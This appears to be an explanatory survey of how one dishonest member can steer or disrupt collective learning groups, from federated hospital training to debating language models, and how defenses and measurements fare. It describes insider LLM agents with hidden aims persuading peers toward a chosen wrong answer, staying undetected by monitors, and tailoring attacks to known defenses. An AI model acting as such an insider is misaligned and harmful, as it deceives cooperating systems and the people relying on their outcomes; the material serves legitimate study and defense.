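# How one insider can steer a cooperative group of learning agents, and how far defenses stop it

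## What collective learning is and how one member can misuse it

In collective learning, several computers, organizations or AI systems work together to find one answer or train one model. Each member works from its own data or reasoning and passes on a result. An aggregation rule, such as an average, a median or a majority vote, combines these results into a single outcome. Engineers build such groups because the members together hold more information than any one of them, and because privacy law, cost or distance often prevents them from gathering it in one place.

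Collective learning procedures usually assume that every member wants what the group wants. *Optimization under Attack* (Aldawsari and Pournaras, 2025) makes this point about distributed optimization, in which many machines jointly search for the best plan, and *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes it about groups of language models. If even one member wants something else, it can send the others whatever serves its own purpose, and they will build on it.

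### Three groups and what they gain

Three temperature sensors stand in a row in a greenhouse, and each has radio contact only with the sensors next to it. They read 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and the goal is for all three to reach the average, 21, even though the two end sensors can't communicate directly. In consensus learning, each sensor in each round replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own estimate and its neighbors'. Here, each end sensor gives its own estimate a weight of two thirds and its neighbor's one third, while the middle sensor weights all three equally. After one round the estimates are 18.7, 21 and 23.3, and after ten rounds all three are within a tenth of a degree of 21. *Distributed multi-object tracking over sensor networks* (2015) gives the general condition for this to work: the weights each sensor applies sum to one, the weights applied to each sensor's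 estimate across the network also sum to one, and after some number of rounds every estimate depends on every original reading.

Averaging makes the sensors more accurate because their independent reading errors partly cancel. *Distributed Consensus Algorithms in Sensor Networks* (2007) proves that, even when links drop out at random and noise corrupts the messages, one version of the averaging still brings the sensors to agreement on an unbiased estimate, one that is not systematically too high or too low. The proof depends on the faults being random rather than directed toward a particular result.

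Hospitals have a different reason to learn together, since they are often not allowed to share patient records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own patients' records and sends a server only a model update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its answers). The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and sends the improved model back. Members commonly compute an update from a gradient, which lists how fast the model's error would rise with a slight increase in each parameter. Training then moves the parameters the opposite way to reduce the error.

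The gains can be large. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022), 71 sites on six continents trained a model to outline a rare brain tumor on scans, using data from 6,314 patients. For the part of the tumor that surgeons target, the shared model's outlines matched the experts' 33 percent better than those of a starting model trained on 231 public cases. The improvement was 27 percent on patients from hospitals that did not take part in the training.

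Small hospitals have the most to gain from collective learning. In *Exploring the limits of localization*, Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026) used data from 23 US hospitals to predict kidney injury after heart surgery. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random patient who develops the injury above one who does not. Models that hospitals trained alone scored 0.770, a combination of the hospitals' models scored 0.826, and a model trained on pooled records scored 0.856. The project combined finished models in a single exchange instead of sending updates back and forth. Five hospitals had too few cases to train their own model, and the combined model scored above 0.80 at three of them.

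A server that discards unusual updates risks discarding honest ones, because members can differ in ways that make their updates look unusual. Researchers call these differences heterogeneity. In *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the largest of six HIV care sites was in Haiti, where HIV is several times more common than in the other countries and doctors have fewer treatments to offer. Such a server might well discard Haiti's update.

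Language models can pool their reasoning through multi-agent debate. In the version that Ju and colleagues study, each model first answers a multiple-choice question independently, then reads the others' answers and short arguments, reconsiders, and answers again. After three rounds, a majority vote decides the group's answer. A model that has made a calculation error can correct itself when another model shows the right derivation, but only if good arguments can change its answer. A model that never changed its answer could not be misled by a dishonest one, but it would also gain nothing from the debate.

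In shared training, members cannot practically check each other's work. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) explains that to verify an update, the other machines would need the same data and have to repeat the same heavy computation, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work. Without doing so, they cannot tell whether a member computed its update from real data.

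### Honest members, insiders and Byzantine members

An honest member follows the agreed procedure, even if its answers are wrong. In the tumor project, Site 48 was an honest member by Pati and colleagues' account, but its scans carried wrong labels. Pati and colleagues caught gross labeling errors during training, because those visibly lowered the shared model's score. They found subtler errors, including Site 48's, only afterwards, by looking for sites on which the model scored unusually low. Site 48's errors did no noticeable harm to the shared model.

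An insider is a member with ordinary access to the group that secretly pursues a goal conflicting with the group's. It needs no stolen passwords and no control over the network. The insider in Ju and colleagues' experiments reads what any member reads, sends messages and declares answers, and those are its only means of influence. Insiders can arise in quite different ways:

- An attacker may have taken over a member that used to be honest.
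- A member may have interests of its own. Aldawsari and Pournaras give the example of households on a shared power grid that manipulate their consumption data for the sake of their own comfort, which can end in blackouts.
- The member may be an AI model with a hidden aim. Ju and colleagues point to recent research in which language models behaved harmfully while outwardly keeping to their assigned roles.

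How an insider arises affects how many a defender should expect. A break-in may reach only one machine, but a hidden aim acquired in training would presumably be present in every copy of the model, so a group of four copies could contain four insiders.

A Byzantine member is the standard worst-case model of a faulty or dishonest member. It may send anything, including different messages to different members. Aldawsari and Pournaras use the term more narrowly, for a member that can tell different members different things, and call one that sends everyone the same value "malicious." Theorists usually also assume that a Byzantine member knows a great deal. Blanchard and colleagues and Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, both assume it knows the whole system, which for Blanchard and colleagues includes the other members' contributions.

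A real insider will usually know less than that, but a Byzantine member doesn't need to have a goal. A broken computer that sends out garbage counts as one. A proof that holds against every Byzantine member therefore covers insiders too, as long as the proof's other assumptions hold. Experiments don't give the same guarantee, because a defense that withstood garbage in a test may still fail against a member with a plan.

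### Noise and steering in a group of four

Suppose four members estimate a quantity and take the plain average. Three are honest and report 19, 20 and 21, which add up to 60. The fourth sends a random number between 0 and 40. The average lands somewhere between 15 and 25, typically about 3 away from 20. Any single result is unreliable, but the errors fall on both sides of 20, so over many repetitions the results average out to 20.

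If the fourth member knows the other three values, which add up to 60, it can make the group's average any number it wants. To get 30, it sends 4 × 30 − 60 = 60, and the average is (60 + 60) ÷ 4 = 30. To get 1,000 it sends 3,940, and to get −5 it sends −80.

The random sender degrades the group by making the outcome worse or blocking agreement, without aiming for a particular outcome. The informed sender steers the group to an outcome the sender chose. Steering doesn't necessarily make the result less accurate. If the fourth member wanted 20.5 and the true value happened to be 20.5, the insider would still have chosen the group's answer, but that answer would be better than the one the honest three would have given.

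Blanchard and colleagues prove the general version, in which a server adds up the members' contributions using any fixed, nonzero weights. A member who knows what the others sent can make the total equal anything. It subtracts the others' weighted contributions from its target and divides the remainder by its own weight. The same arithmetic works on every parameter of a model at once, so in shared training the insider can dictate the whole update. The smaller a member's weight, the more it must change its own contribution. To move a plain average by 1, it must shift its value by the size of the group, which is 4 here and would be 71 in a group as large as the tumor project.

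In practice, an insider may have to guess the others' values. If it guessed that they totaled 57 when the true total was 60, it would send 63 and get 30.75 instead of 30. Only a quarter of the guessing error reaches the result, so even a rough guess can bring the result close to the insider's target.

Absurd values also stand out. If the group rejected any value outside the range from 10 to 30, the average would stay between 17.5 and 22.5. The insider could still choose any average in that range, and to get 20.5 it would need to send only 22, one more than the highest honest value. Training a model repeats this averaging many times. Small random pushes would mostly cancel out, but small pushes in one direction can add up unless the honest members' later contributions pull the model back.

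Ju and colleagues ran experiments on both kinds of harm, each with three honest language models and one insider. In the first, the models started at random positions on a line from 0 to 20, and the honest ones tried to gather at a single position within ten rounds. They succeeded in 45.8 percent of games without an attack, 30.4 percent when the insider moved at random, and 14.0 percent when the insider was trained to keep them apart. The trained insider's damage was all of the degrading kind, because its training rewarded disagreement rather than any particular position.

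To measure steering, the experimenters chose one wrong option for each question in advance, and the insider argued for it. In at least 68.5 percent of debates, the majority of the honest models ended up choosing that option. Without an attack, the honest majority was right 69.1 percent of the time, so it can have chosen that option in at most 30.9 percent of debates. The insider's own vote did not count toward these majorities, so it could influence them only through what it told the others.

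### From generals to language models

The worst-case member is called Byzantine after a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals camped around an enemy city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors. Lamport later recalled that he chose a story because stories attract attention to a problem, and that he first made the generals Albanian but changed them to Byzantine after a colleague objected.

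One traitor among three generals can prevent the loyal ones from agreeing. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare notes. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second reports that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first cannot tell which. Adding a fourth general solves this case, because the three lieutenants can tell each other what they heard and each follow the majority. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f traitors if messages carry no unforgeable signature.

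Lamport and colleagues set two requirements. The loyal generals must all settle on the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. A traitor who breaks the first requirement degrades the group, while one who breaks the second comes close to steering it. Lamport and colleagues found "a bad plan" hard to define precisely, so they relied on a robust rule such as a majority vote. They argued that a few traitors can tip a majority only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan can be called bad. That is enough for a commander who only wants a defensible decision, but it offers little reassurance to someone guarding against steering, because an insider with its own preference would look for exactly those close decisions.

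Shortly before the story appeared, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, overturned the common belief that three processors could cope if one of them was faulty. In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues and Chen and colleagues brought Byzantine members into machine learning, the latter specifically with federated learning in mind. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), then showed that in a team that learns by trial and error, one member can lead all the others to optimize its own objective instead of the team's. In such a team, a policy is the rule a member uses to pick an action in each situation, and a reward is the number it receives after acting, which it learns to maximize over time. Work on groups of language models followed, and the attacks that Ju and colleagues reproduce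 for comparison begin with one that Amayuelas and colleagues published in 2024. In those groups a contribution is a piece of text, and no formula gives the sentence that will move the other models to a chosen answer, so attackers search for persuasive messages or train a model to write them.

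## Stating the threat and measuring whether a group was steered

In the group of four, the dishonest member could dictate the average because it knew the other three values and could send any number it liked. Without that knowledge or freedom, it would have less control. A claim that a group withstands an insider therefore means little unless the assessor specifies what the insider knows and what it can send.

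### Six questions about the insider

- What does it see? *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), which deals with agents that pass parts of a task along a chain, assumes that the attacker sees only what the agent it controls would see. That includes who the other agents are and what they offer, the user's original task, and any intermediate results that reach that agent. The usual Byzantine member sees everything.
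- What may it send? In the same threat model, the agent may send any message to anyone, ignore a task, or sit on it for as long as it likes. An insider that must send everyone the same message has fewer options than one that can tell each member a different story.
- What does it know of the other members and of the defense? If it knows which language model the others run on, it can rehearse on a copy. If it knows the defense, it can keep its contributions just inside the limits.
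- How many rounds does it have? Each round gives a persuader another attempt. An insider that only wants to block agreement prefers a short deadline, since it merely has to hold out until then.
- Can it create extra identities? *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes the Sybil attack for AI agents, in which one adversary runs many agents whose identities are each valid. Checking credentials one by one doesn't reveal that they belong together.
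- What outcome does it want? It may want one particular answer, any wrong answer, or no agreement at all. It may also want to stay hidden, for instance by getting an honest agent to carry out the harmful action, so that the trail leads to the wrong member.

Changing the answer to one of these questions can change the conclusion about the same system. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) built systems in which a manager model splits a task into parts, gives each part to a group of ten agents and combines their replies. Two dishonest agents in one group worked together, so the results are not for a single insider. Under one of the aggregation rules, DecentLLMs, several language models score every reply and the manager keeps the highest-scoring one.

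On education tasks, the dishonest pair got its chosen answer 46 percent of the time when it didn't know the honest replies, the rule, or which model the manager ran on, and 84 percent of the time when it knew all three. Knowing the rule mattered most. A pair that lacked only the rule reached 53 percent, while a pair that lacked only the honest replies reached 75 percent. An assessor who assumes the rule will stay secret would therefore rate the system as much safer than would an assessor who assumes it will leak.

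The number of identities an attacker controls matters in the same way. Wang and colleagues also propose their own rule, SecMAS, which keeps the reply closest in meaning to a certain number of the others. That number depends on f, the number of dishonest agents the defense is built to tolerate. SecMAS withstood two dishonest agents in ten when the experimenters set f to 2 or more, but became vulnerable when they set it to 1. If one attacker can register a second agent, an assessor who counts attackers instead of agents will set f too low.

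### What to measure

The easiest measure is loss of accuracy, the drop in the share of correct decisions compared with the same group without an insider. It measures damage but doesn't show which outcomes the group chose when it was wrong. For that, an assessor needs the adoption rate, the share of decisions in which the group ends up with the insider's chosen outcome.

Suppose a group makes 100 decisions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. Before the test, the assessor picks one wrong option for each decision as the insider's target. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

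| | Correct | Insider's target | Other two wrong options | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insider | 70 | 10 | 20 | – |
| Attack that spreads confusion | 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Attack that steers | 40 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

Both attacks reduce the number of correct decisions by 30, so they are equally bad by accuracy. Under the confusing attack, a third of the wrong decisions fall on the target, the same share as without an insider. The target's count rises from 10 to 20 only because the total number of errors doubles. Under the steering attack, 50 of the 60 wrong decisions fall on the target.

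An insider might also leave the 70 correct decisions unchanged and move 18 of the 20 other errors to its target. The group would then choose the target 28 times with no loss of accuracy. With only two options, steering can't be distinguished from a loss of accuracy, because every error is a choice of the target. A test for steering therefore needs questions with several wrong answers. The assessor must also specify the target in advance, or any popular wrong answer could be mistaken for the insider's work.

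A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. Accuracy is an especially poor way to detect one, because the model can respond to all other inputs as before. For backdoors, *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) reports both test accuracy and the rate at which crafted inputs trigger the planted behavior.

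Many groups produce a text instead of choosing an option, and a text can support the attacker's target only partly. *FlowSteer* (2026) grades the final text from 0 (it firmly states the correct view) to 10 (it presents the attacker's claim as the truth). A text that hedges scores 3 to 5, for example if it calls two kinds of disk drive equally good for a job that suits only one of them. A yes-or-no measure would probably miss this hedging, even though it may be all an insider needs.

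The insider's share of the final result is how much its contribution counts. When agents contribute numbers, the assessor changes the insider's number by a known amount and measures how far the result moves. In a plain average of four numbers, the share is one quarter. An argument can't be changed by a known amount, but the assessor can run the same questions twice with the insider arguing for different options. If the group picks option B on 50 of 100 questions when the insider argues for B, and on 15 when it argues for C, the insider's choice of option accounts for the difference of 35 decisions.

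Separate rates of success and identification don't show how often an insider succeeds without being identified. If an insider succeeds in half of all debates and a monitor identifies it in half, the monitor may have caught it in all of the debates where it succeeded or in none of them. Ju and colleagues therefore count the debates in which the honest majority chose the target and the monitor did not identify the insider. Their monitor, a language model that reads the transcript, named some member as the insider in 20.5 percent of debates that had no insider, so an accusation by itself is weak evidence.

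All of these measures should apply to the group's final outcome. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) followed attacks through long tasks in which agents find each other, exchange results and use tools. Each task was run in two versions that differed in one property under the attacker's control. The first step of the attack often succeeded in at least 90 percent of cases, but the share of those successes that led to harm to the task ranged from 7.1 to 100 percent. Later agents sometimes checked the false information and stopped it. A test that ended at the first step would have missed these differences in harm.

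The definition of success can also make attacks hard to compare. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks, tests teams of four agents in education, law, finance, health care and news. It grades each attack by whether the system refused at once, refused after some delay, tried the harmful action and failed, or completed it. With GPT-4 agents under a central coordinator, attacks in which a single agent produced wrong or nonsensical output succeeded in 34 percent of cases, while attacks by colluding agents succeeded in 4 percent. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because in several collusion cases one agent completed its harmful task and the other didn't, which lowered the score. These percentages therefore don't show that collusion is less dangerous.

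### Control runs

A group's answers can change for many reasons besides the insider, so the first control is to run the same group on the same questions with an honest member in the insider's place. This run measures the group's baseline accuracy and how often it picks the target when no one is steering it. It can't replace a test under attack. In *Under the Influence* (2026), models solved tasks with an advisor who was sometimes malicious, and a model's score without advice did not reliably predict its score under bad advice.

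In the second control, members reconsider their answers without seeing any message from the others. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this control is needed. Five honest copies of GPT-4o independently answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where their answers differed, each copy then answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its own first answer: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 member-question pairs.

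Members changed their answers in 37.0 percent of pairs when they reconsidered alone, in 46.9 percent when they saw the others' answers, and in 50.6 percent when they also saw the reasoning. More than half of the 2,436 changes in the second condition came from members who had also changed their answers when alone. Without the first condition, an experimenter might have attributed all 2,436 to peer influence. Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the member kept its answer when alone but switched to another member's answer after seeing the others' answers. Of the 960 changes that meet this definition, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

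The 37 percent covers only questions on which the copies already disagreed, so it is not a general rate. It also varies by model, from 11.9 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1 percent for Qwen3-Plus. Qwen3-Plus changed its answer less often when it saw the others' answers, in 47.8 percent of pairs, so subtracting 74.1 from 47.8 would make the peers' influence negative. The wording of the request also affects the rate. In a separate test on 198 science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7 percent when asked to reconsider. The control should therefore use the same model and instruction as the debate. The strict test relies on one solitary answer per member, so a member whose answers vary at random may pass or fail by luck.

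The same experiment shows that a group's answers can change without changing its accuracy. The majority vote was right on 77.35 percent of the 4,900 questions both when members reconsidered alone and when they read each other's reasoning. Yet between the two conditions, the vote went from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107. There was no insider here, but if one had caused these changes, comparing accuracy would not have revealed them.

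In a third control, the insider states the target answer but gives no argument for it. Hao and colleagues ran a version of this with a single peer, on 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the peer's wrong answer in 64.4 percent of cases when the peer gave no explanation, and in 87.0 percent when it added a plausible false one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 20.0 and 37.2 percent. On these cases, most of the insider's apparent success with GPT-4o would have come from naming an answer. The remaining difference can't all be attributed to the quality of the argument, because the messages with explanations were also longer.

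### A group that fails on its own

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, studied an insider that only degrades the group's ability to agree. Each honest language model started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the honest models' starting numbers. The honest models had no preference among these numbers. The insider was instructed to keep them from agreeing, so it had no target number either.

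Without an insider, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached it in 67.4 percent of runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 percent. Groups of four agreed in 46.6 percent of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3 percent. If a study reported only runs with an insider, readers would blame the insider for many failures that happen anyway.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four insiders to eight honest copies of the larger model, and agreement became even rarer. Nearly all the failures came from running out of time, and the group seldom stopped on an invalid result. The small number of invalid results is only weak evidence that such groups resist steering, because these insiders weren't trying to steer. The scoring would also have missed some steering. If an insider wanted a high number and persuaded the group to agree on the highest starting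 value of any honest agent, the run would have counted as a success.

Each setting was also run only 25 times. By the method Berdoz and colleagues use for their error margins, an outcome that never appears in 25 runs could still occur up to 13 percent of the time. Their insiders had to send every member the same message and could not forge identities, so an insider without these limits might do more damage.

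### Testing a defense

An attack that ignores the defense is a weak test of it, so a fair test needs an adaptive insider, one that knows the defense and adjusts to it. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tailored attacks to each of seven defenses for federated learning and broke most of the defenses with one or two dishonest participants out of 20. Many of the defenses caught only large manipulations or only small ones, so an insider that knew which kind a defense caught could use the other. Ju and colleagues did not retrain their insider against the defenses they tested, so their results may overstate how well those defenses work.

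The attack must also work when there is no defense, because otherwise any defense would look perfect. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a critique of how researchers test defenses for federated learning, describes a large simulated network of devices in which an attack had no effect even on a plain average.

Finally, a defense runs all the time, even though most groups will usually have no insider, and it can lower agreement when nobody is attacking. In an attack-free consensus game run by Berdoz and colleagues, telling the honest models that dishonest members might be present lowered valid agreement for Qwen3-14B from 75.4 to 59.1 percent. One message filter that Ju and colleagues tried cut agreement in their attack-free game from 45.8 to 25.1 percent.

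Kavathekar and colleagues include this loss in their score. They rate each system for safety under attack and for performance on harmless tasks, then combine the two ratings in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. Among teams whose agents took turns in a fixed order in the AutoGen framework, the one running on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the best safety rating, 54 out of 100, but the worst rating on harmless tasks, 17, giving it a combined score of 26. An assessor should still ask for both ratings, because a low combined score doesn't show whether a system is unsafe or performs poorly on harmless tasks.

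## Groups that average opinions: how much one unyielding member counts

In a group that averages opinions, an assessor can calculate one member's influence before running any test. That influence depends on who listens to whom and how firmly the honest members hold on to their own views.

The insider has an easier job here than in a group that averages only once. It doesn't need to know the others' values, because it can state its target and never change it.

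### Plain averaging

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described repeated averaging as a model of how people come to agree. The greenhouse sensors follow the same rule, with temperatures in place of opinions, and their weights make every reading count equally in the result. According to *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), a group with other weights can still converge, but on an average of the starting opinions in which central members count for more.

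A member that never updates puts all its weight on its own opinion. Suppose four members are meant to weight all four opinions equally, but one is an insider who stays at 1 while the three honest members start at 0. The honest members always share the same opinion, x, which becomes 0.75x + 0.25 in each round. It reaches 0.25 after one round, 0.44 after two, 0.58 after three and about 0.94 after ten. Each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 1, so the honest members' opinion converges to 1. If the insider had averaged like everyone else, all four would have settled on 0.25 after one round, so refusing to update raises its share of the outcome from a quarter to the whole.

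The insider's weight affects only how fast the honest members converge on its opinion. In a group of 71 with equal weights, they need 49 rounds to get halfway. The insider also doesn't need direct contact with everyone. If the greenhouse sensor that read 25 degrees stopped updating, whether through a fault or dishonesty, its neighbor would be at 23.8 after ten rounds and the far sensor, which has no direct contact with it, at 23.1. Both would end at 25 instead of 21.

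The group can settle only when every honest member holds the insider's value. Suppose it settled with some honest members elsewhere, and take the member farthest from that value. That member's opinion is an average of opinions that are no farther away, so they must all be just as far away. The same is true of the members who hold those opinions, and so on along the chain until it reaches the insider. But the insider's distance is zero, so the group can't have settled that way.

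In *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) proved that the result still holds when each opinion in the model is a random yes or no. Figura and colleagues extended the result to teams that learn by trial and error.

One possible defense against the insider is an honest member that never yields. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) shows that two unyielding members with different opinions make agreement impossible, and that a member that listens equally to both ends up halfway between them. In the group of four, an honest member fixed at 0 would stop the takeover by holding the two flexible members at 0.5.

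An insider that picks a target between the honest members' starting opinions also sends no extreme values, so a rule that trims such values would not remove the insider's at first.

### Members that hold on to their first view

Under plain averaging, honest members eventually lose all trace of where they started. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model in which members stay attached to their starting views. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply it to groups of language models, whose instructions stay the same throughout a discussion and may keep drawing them back to their first answer. In their version, each member updates as follows:

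next view = γ × starting view + (1 − γ) × [α × current view + (1 − α) × weighted average of the others' views]

Both γ (stubbornness) and α (inertia) lie between 0 and 1. On a multiple-choice question, a view is a list of probabilities, one per option, and the rule applies to each probability separately.

Take a member with γ = 0.25 and α = 0.5. It gives 25 percent of the weight to its starting view, 37.5 percent to its current view and 37.5 percent to the others. Once opinions stop changing, the current view and the next view are the same, so the current view drops out of the calculation. What remains is a contest between the starting view and the others, in the ratio 25 to 37.5, or 40 to 60. This member's susceptibility, the weight it gives to others' opinions relative to its own starting view, is therefore 0.6. The general formula is

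susceptibility = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)]

Plain averaging is the case where γ is 0 and susceptibility is 1. A little attachment changes the result a lot. If the three honest members in the group of four have a susceptibility of 0.6 and still treat the other members equally, they settle at 0.33 instead of 1.

Under the conditions in *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), every member's final view is a weighted average of all the starting views, with weights that add up to one. An assessor can therefore calculate the insider's share of the outcome.

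### Hub, full connection and leaf

Abedini and colleagues calculate this share for an insider that never yields, in two kinds of network. The share is how far the group's average final view shifts when the insider's starting view moves by 1. In a star network, one member (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), who hear only from the hub. Many systems with a coordinating model have this shape. In a fully connected network, everyone hears everyone.

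In the formulas below, N is the number of members, s is the susceptibility of the honest members, and w is the attention weight, the share of an honest member's outside influence that comes from the insider. The last two columns use N = 6, s = 0.6 and w = 0.2, so the insider gets no more attention than any of its peers.

| Insider's position | Insider's share | Share in the example | Average shift of the honest members |
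|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 1/N + s(N − 1)/N | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Fully connected group | 1/N + ws(N − 1) / (N[1 − s(1 − w)]) | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Leaf of a star | 1/N + ws[1 + (N − 2)s] / (N[1 − s²(1 − w)]) | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The term 1/N comes from the insider's own opinion, which counts in the average like any other member's. The last column leaves this term out, so it better shows how far the insider persuades the others. An insider at the hub has only two and a half times the share of one at a leaf, but moves the honest members about five times as far.

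When the insider is at the hub, each leaf hears from nobody else, so its final view is 40 percent its own starting view and 60 percent the insider's. The attention weight doesn't affect this split.

In the fully connected group, the insider directly moves each honest member by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The other honest members also shift and pass that shift on, so each one's total shift, m, satisfies m = 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8m), which gives m ≈ 0.23. Nearly half of the insider's influence therefore comes through other honest members, and an assessor who examined only the insider's own exchanges would miss that part.

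A leaf influences the other leaves only through the honest hub. The hub moves by 0.17, and each of the other leaves moves by 60 percent of that, or 0.10.

Abedini and colleagues treat a group as hijacked when the insider's share exceeds one half. In a six-member star, an insider at the hub can hijack the group if the leaves' susceptibility is above 0.4. With susceptibility at 0.6, an insider in a fully connected group of six would need 44 percent of the others' attention, and an insider at a leaf of the star would need 97 percent of the hub's. If the star had a seventh member, an insider at a leaf could not hijack it even with all of the hub's attention.

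An insider with a share below one half can still make the group choose wrongly. Suppose there are two options, the honest members all start out 60 percent confident in the right one, and the insider gives it 0 percent. If the insider's share is 0.26, the group's average confidence falls to 44 percent and it picks the wrong option. As with Lamport's generals, the group is vulnerable when the decision is close.

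### What adding honest members does

If honest members spread their attention equally, each new one takes some away from the insider. With susceptibility still at 0.6, the shares become:

| Members | Hub | Fully connected | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

As the group grows, the insider's share approaches zero in the fully connected group and at a leaf. At the hub, the share barely changes, because each new leaf brings its own view but hears only the insider. Like the other leaves, it ends up 60 percent of the way to the insider's position. The insider's share therefore never falls below the leaves' susceptibility. A real coordinator could do more harm by misreporting what the leaves tell it, which the model does not include.

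The dilution also fails if the insider is persuasive enough to keep its attention weight as the group grows. If it holds 20 percent of everyone's attention regardless of group size, its share never falls below 0.23 in a fully connected group or 0.10 at a leaf. Adding honest members therefore helps much less against such an insider than against one that receives an ordinary amount of attention.

Lowering susceptibility works in every position. Cutting it from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the three shares in a group of six to 0.42, 0.23 and 0.19. However, honest members then also correct each other less. Abedini and colleagues point out that a stubborn member that is honest but wrong gains influence for the same reason a stubborn insider does. They prefer to lower the attention weight of suspect members, and the trust scores they test as a defense are meant to do this.

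### The test on six language models

To test whether language models behave this way, Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round discussions on 100 everyday-knowledge questions and 100 questions about choosing a software tool, each with five options. In the main experiment, each group had six members, one of which was given a random wrong option and defended it throughout as its own opinion. They repeated this with six language models.

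The experimenters never showed the models the equation. They had each model give a probability for every option in each round, then found the parameter values that best reproduced those numbers. R², the share of the variation in the stated beliefs that the fitted equation accounts for, ranged from 0.851 for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, to 0.982 for Gemini 3 Flash.

A close fit is easier to get when the parameters are fitted to each discussion, so Abedini and colleagues also fitted the equation to the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three. R² then ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. This test is weaker than it sounds because most discussions settle in fewer than ten rounds. In one they describe, every honest member had adopted the insider's option by the second round. Predicting no change after the seventh round would probably have done well too.

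They then measured attack success on questions that the honest members answered correctly without an insider. An attack on an honest member succeeded if the member began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. The average success rate was 0.65 with the insider at the hub, 0.33 in fully connected groups and 0.24 with the insider at a leaf. The order was the same for each of the six models, averaged over its settings. Without an insider, the rate was between 0 and 0.14.

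The similarity between these rates and the shares of 0.67, 0.36 and 0.26 calculated above is a coincidence. The shares come from a susceptibility and an attention weight chosen for illustration, and they measure how far opinions move rather than how often an attack succeeds in moving them far enough to change an answer.

Suppose every honest member starts out 90 percent sure of the right option. With the same illustrative values, members of the fully connected group would end up 69 percent sure and keep their answer, so the attack would never succeed. Leaves around an insider at the hub would end up 36 percent sure and switch, so the attack would always succeed. The shares would still be 0.36 and 0.67. Theory and experiment can be compared only on the order of the positions, and they agree on it.

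The success rate counts any wrong answer, so it does not measure how often the insider's preferred option was adopted, though most of the wrong answers were presumably that option.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the insider's position. In fully connected groups, average success ranged from 0.09 for GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B to 0.67 for Ministral-3-14B. Larger groups generally did better, and the improvement was smallest when the insider was at the hub, as the theory predicts. But the experiment covered only groups of four to eight, too narrow a range to show whether the insider's influence fades in a large group.

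### Prompted personalities and stated beliefs

Abedini and colleagues told the honest members how agreeable to be, including roughly how far to shift their beliefs. Models that follow an instruction to move part of the way toward their peers will naturally fit an equation that assumes they do this, so the close fit is weaker evidence about models without such instructions.

The instructions also produced a result that the equation doesn't predict. More agreeable members should be easier to mislead in every position. With the insider at the hub, they were: for GPT-OSS-120B, attack success was 0.95 with highly agreeable members and 0.21 with moderately agreeable ones. In fully connected groups of the same model, the order reversed, with success below 0.05 for the highly agreeable members and 0.14 for the moderate ones. GPT-5 mini showed the same reversal. (One caption in the paper calls this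 trait stubbornness, but the insider, which the text describes as highly stubborn, has the low setting, so the trait must be agreeableness.)

Perhaps the agreeable members followed the majority, which was honest and usually right at the start. An equal-weight average gives four members who agree four times the weight of one dissenter, whereas a member that follows the majority ignores the dissenter entirely. If that is the explanation, the equation overstates one insider's influence against a solid honest majority and would understate the danger once the insider has won over a majority.

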